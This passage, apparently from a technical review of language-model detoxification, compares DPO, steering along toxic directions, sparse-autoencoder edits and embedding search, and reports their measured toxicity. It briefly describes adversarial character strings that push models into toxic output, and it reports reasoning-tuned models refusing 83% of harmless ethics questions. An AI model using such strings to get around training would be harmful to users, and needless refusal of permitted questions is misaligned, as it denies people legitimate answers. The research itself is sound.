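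Coalson and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They took 426 prompts after which Pythia-1B favoured a toxic token and read off the model's provisional prediction at each layer. In both the original model and the DPO version, the toxic token's probability began to rise at around layer 10 and then rose sharply. The two differed only in the last three layers, where DPO lowered the probability only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.13. In the IF-Guide model, the probability never exceeded 0.004. DPO had made this model only moderately less toxic, so more thorough DPO training might give different results.

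Coalson and colleagues also searched for strings of characters that provoke a toxic continuation when added to a prompt. These attacks succeeded about 40% of the time against Pythia-410M, with or without DPO, and 22% against the IF-Guide version, so they could still make the model produce toxic words even after training had penalised them directly.

Ordinary further training may weaken a model's politeness too. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models with models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning. It used about 1,200 toxic prompts and scored only the final answers.

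| Models | Expected toxicity, neutral instruction | Expected toxicity, instruction to avoid toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Rewarded for good reasoning | 31.4% | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuned on written-out reasoning | 41.9% | 40.9% |

The instruction to avoid toxicity made almost no difference to the models in the last row. These models also declined to answer 83% of harmless ethics questions, up from 0.5%, so the fine-tuning may have damaged them more generally. The table also compares both kinds of reasoning model with the same average for instruction-tuned models, so the size of each increase is uncertain.

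### Changing the internal state during generation

Other methods adjust the model's internal state as it writes, without changing its parameters. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) argue that a single toxic direction neglects rare kinds of abuse. Of the 159,571 Jigsaw comments they used, only 478 contained threats. They learned separate directions for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, and a fifth from toxic comments that fitted none of these types. At each step, the program finds the direction $d_k$ most similar to the current state $h$ and subtracts a multiple of it at the last layer. If none has a positive similarity, it subtracts nothing.

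At the last layer, this is nearly the same as penalising tokens. With $v_i$ for the numbers that turn $h$ into token $i$'s logit $u_i$, and apart from any rescaling, the new logit is

$$v_i \cdot (h - \alpha d_k) = u_i - \alpha\,(v_i \cdot d_k)$$

The product $v_i \cdot d_k$ is a fixed score for each token. The method therefore amounts to five fixed tables of token scores, and the context determines which one applies and how strongly. Cho and colleagues tried subtracting at four places, and the last layer also worked best. Toxicity was 0.089 there, compared with 0.164 at layer 24 of 36 and 0.356 at the first layer.

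For GPT-2 Large on the challenging prompts, the separate directions helped most with the kinds of abuse that were rare in the training data:

| Main type of toxicity in the prompt | Untouched | One direction | Separate directions, fixed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insults | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Attacks on identity | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threats | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

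Without the direction learned from unclassified comments, overall toxicity nearly doubled, from 0.140 to 0.274, so the four named types leave out much of what raters call toxic. Perplexity hardly changed, but Cho and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia text, where the program probably seldom subtracts anything. The better evidence of fluency is that human judges found the continuations about as natural as GPT-2's own.

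An adjustment at a middle layer passes through the later layers, so its effect on each token varies with the context. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to choose which directions to adjust. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's internal state as a combination of a few directions out of thousands, many of which people can interpret. The researchers fed in a list of rude words, noted which directions responded to the most tokens, and discarded irrelevant directions by hand.

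Subtracting one of these directions at high strengths reduced GPT-2 Small's toxicity almost to zero but made nearly all of its text incoherent. Gemma-2-2B lost little fluency even at the highest strength, where its toxicity was 0.11. GPT-2's scores on standard language and reasoning tests barely changed even at the strength that made its text incoherent, so such tests cannot detect this kind of damage.

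An autoencoder with 65,000 directions worked less well than one with 16,000 because it split toxicity into narrower concepts. Subtracting several of these directions together made up most of the difference. The instruction-tuned Gemma could still explain where a swear word came from or why slurs do harm, but it sometimes garbled the word itself. It would therefore have some of the same trouble quoting an insult accurately as a model with a fixed penalty.

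Saglam and Kalogerias adjust the prompt's embeddings and need no access to logits. Their program writes a continuation, gets its toxicity score $\Phi$ from Perspective, and looks for a small change to the embeddings $X$ that lowers the score. It tries $N$ random changes $U_i$ of size $\mu$ and averages them, giving more weight to those that change the score most:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

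It then moves $X$ a short step against $g$ and repeats until the score falls below 0.5. On GPT-2 Large this took about three rounds on average. Each altered embedding was still closest to its original word, so the prompt read the same as before.

On the challenging prompts at a temperature of 0.1, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of three fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. The strongest setting of reward-augmented decoding left 4.6%, with a higher perplexity (7.2 against 5.5). But the search stops when Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and Perspective also graded the results, so a rate close to zero is almost guaranteed. The average highest toxicity score was 0.156, slightly worse than the 0.134 for reward-augmented decoding. Saglam and Kalogerias report that their method kept its advantage at comparable perplexity when Detoxify graded the text.

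The search is also slow, taking up to 9 seconds compared with about 1 second for reward-augmented decoding. With 16 random changes per round, the number used for Llama 3.1-8B, three rounds require about 50 continuations. The paper did not compare the search with generating 50 ordinary continuations and keeping the least toxic. The search also needs a model that accepts embeddings as input, which rules out services that accept only text.

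### How often instruction-tuned models still write toxic text

Instruction tuning makes a large difference after harmless prompts and a smaller one after toxic prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* compared two base models, which have had only pretraining, with their instruction-tuned versions:

| Model | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
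|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79.3% | 4.7% |

The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, but that can't be right, because 98.8% is higher than the average maximum score of 0.84 it gives for the same model. They are presumably the usual measure, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Ko and colleagues had found a share of 89% for the instruction-tuned Llama on the challenging prompts.

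*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minorities that are often hostile without using rude words. Between 34% and 40% of the responses were toxic. A penalty on rude words would probably help less with these prompts than with ones that provoke swearing.

By contrast, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found low average toxicity in most models, even with prompts designed to get around their safety training. Commercial and freely downloadable models did about equally well, though some produced highly toxic text in extreme cases.

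Differences in measurement could explain much of this disagreement. Average toxicity can be low even when most prompts have at least one toxic continuation among 25. The tasks also differ, because a chatbot can politely refuse a harmful request, while continuing a rude sentence tends to produce more rudeness. The instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, so current chatbots may do better.

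### What an output penalty still adds

An output penalty can help base models most, because they haven't been trained to avoid toxic text. It can also help models that have been trained against toxicity. Coalson and colleagues found that adding reward-augmented decoding to their IF-Guide model reduced expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.160 to 0.058. Ko and colleagues' context-dependent method also had a large effect on the instruction-tuned Llama. Both methods score tokens in context, so these results don't show how much a fixed table would add.

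Training, like a finite penalty, can make a word rare but cannot rule it out. If a model writes "crap" once in 10,000 tokens and a service generates a million tokens a day, the word will appear about 100 times a day. A ban on every relevant token sequence would reduce that number to zero, but would not stop respellings or insults made of ordinary words.

A penalty also suits developers who can run a model but lack the data or computing power to retrain it. It still works if later fine-tuning makes the model less polite, as long as the tokenizer stays the same. Customers of commercial services usually can't retrain the model either, but many can't access its logits, so they have to rely on instructions or check the finished text.
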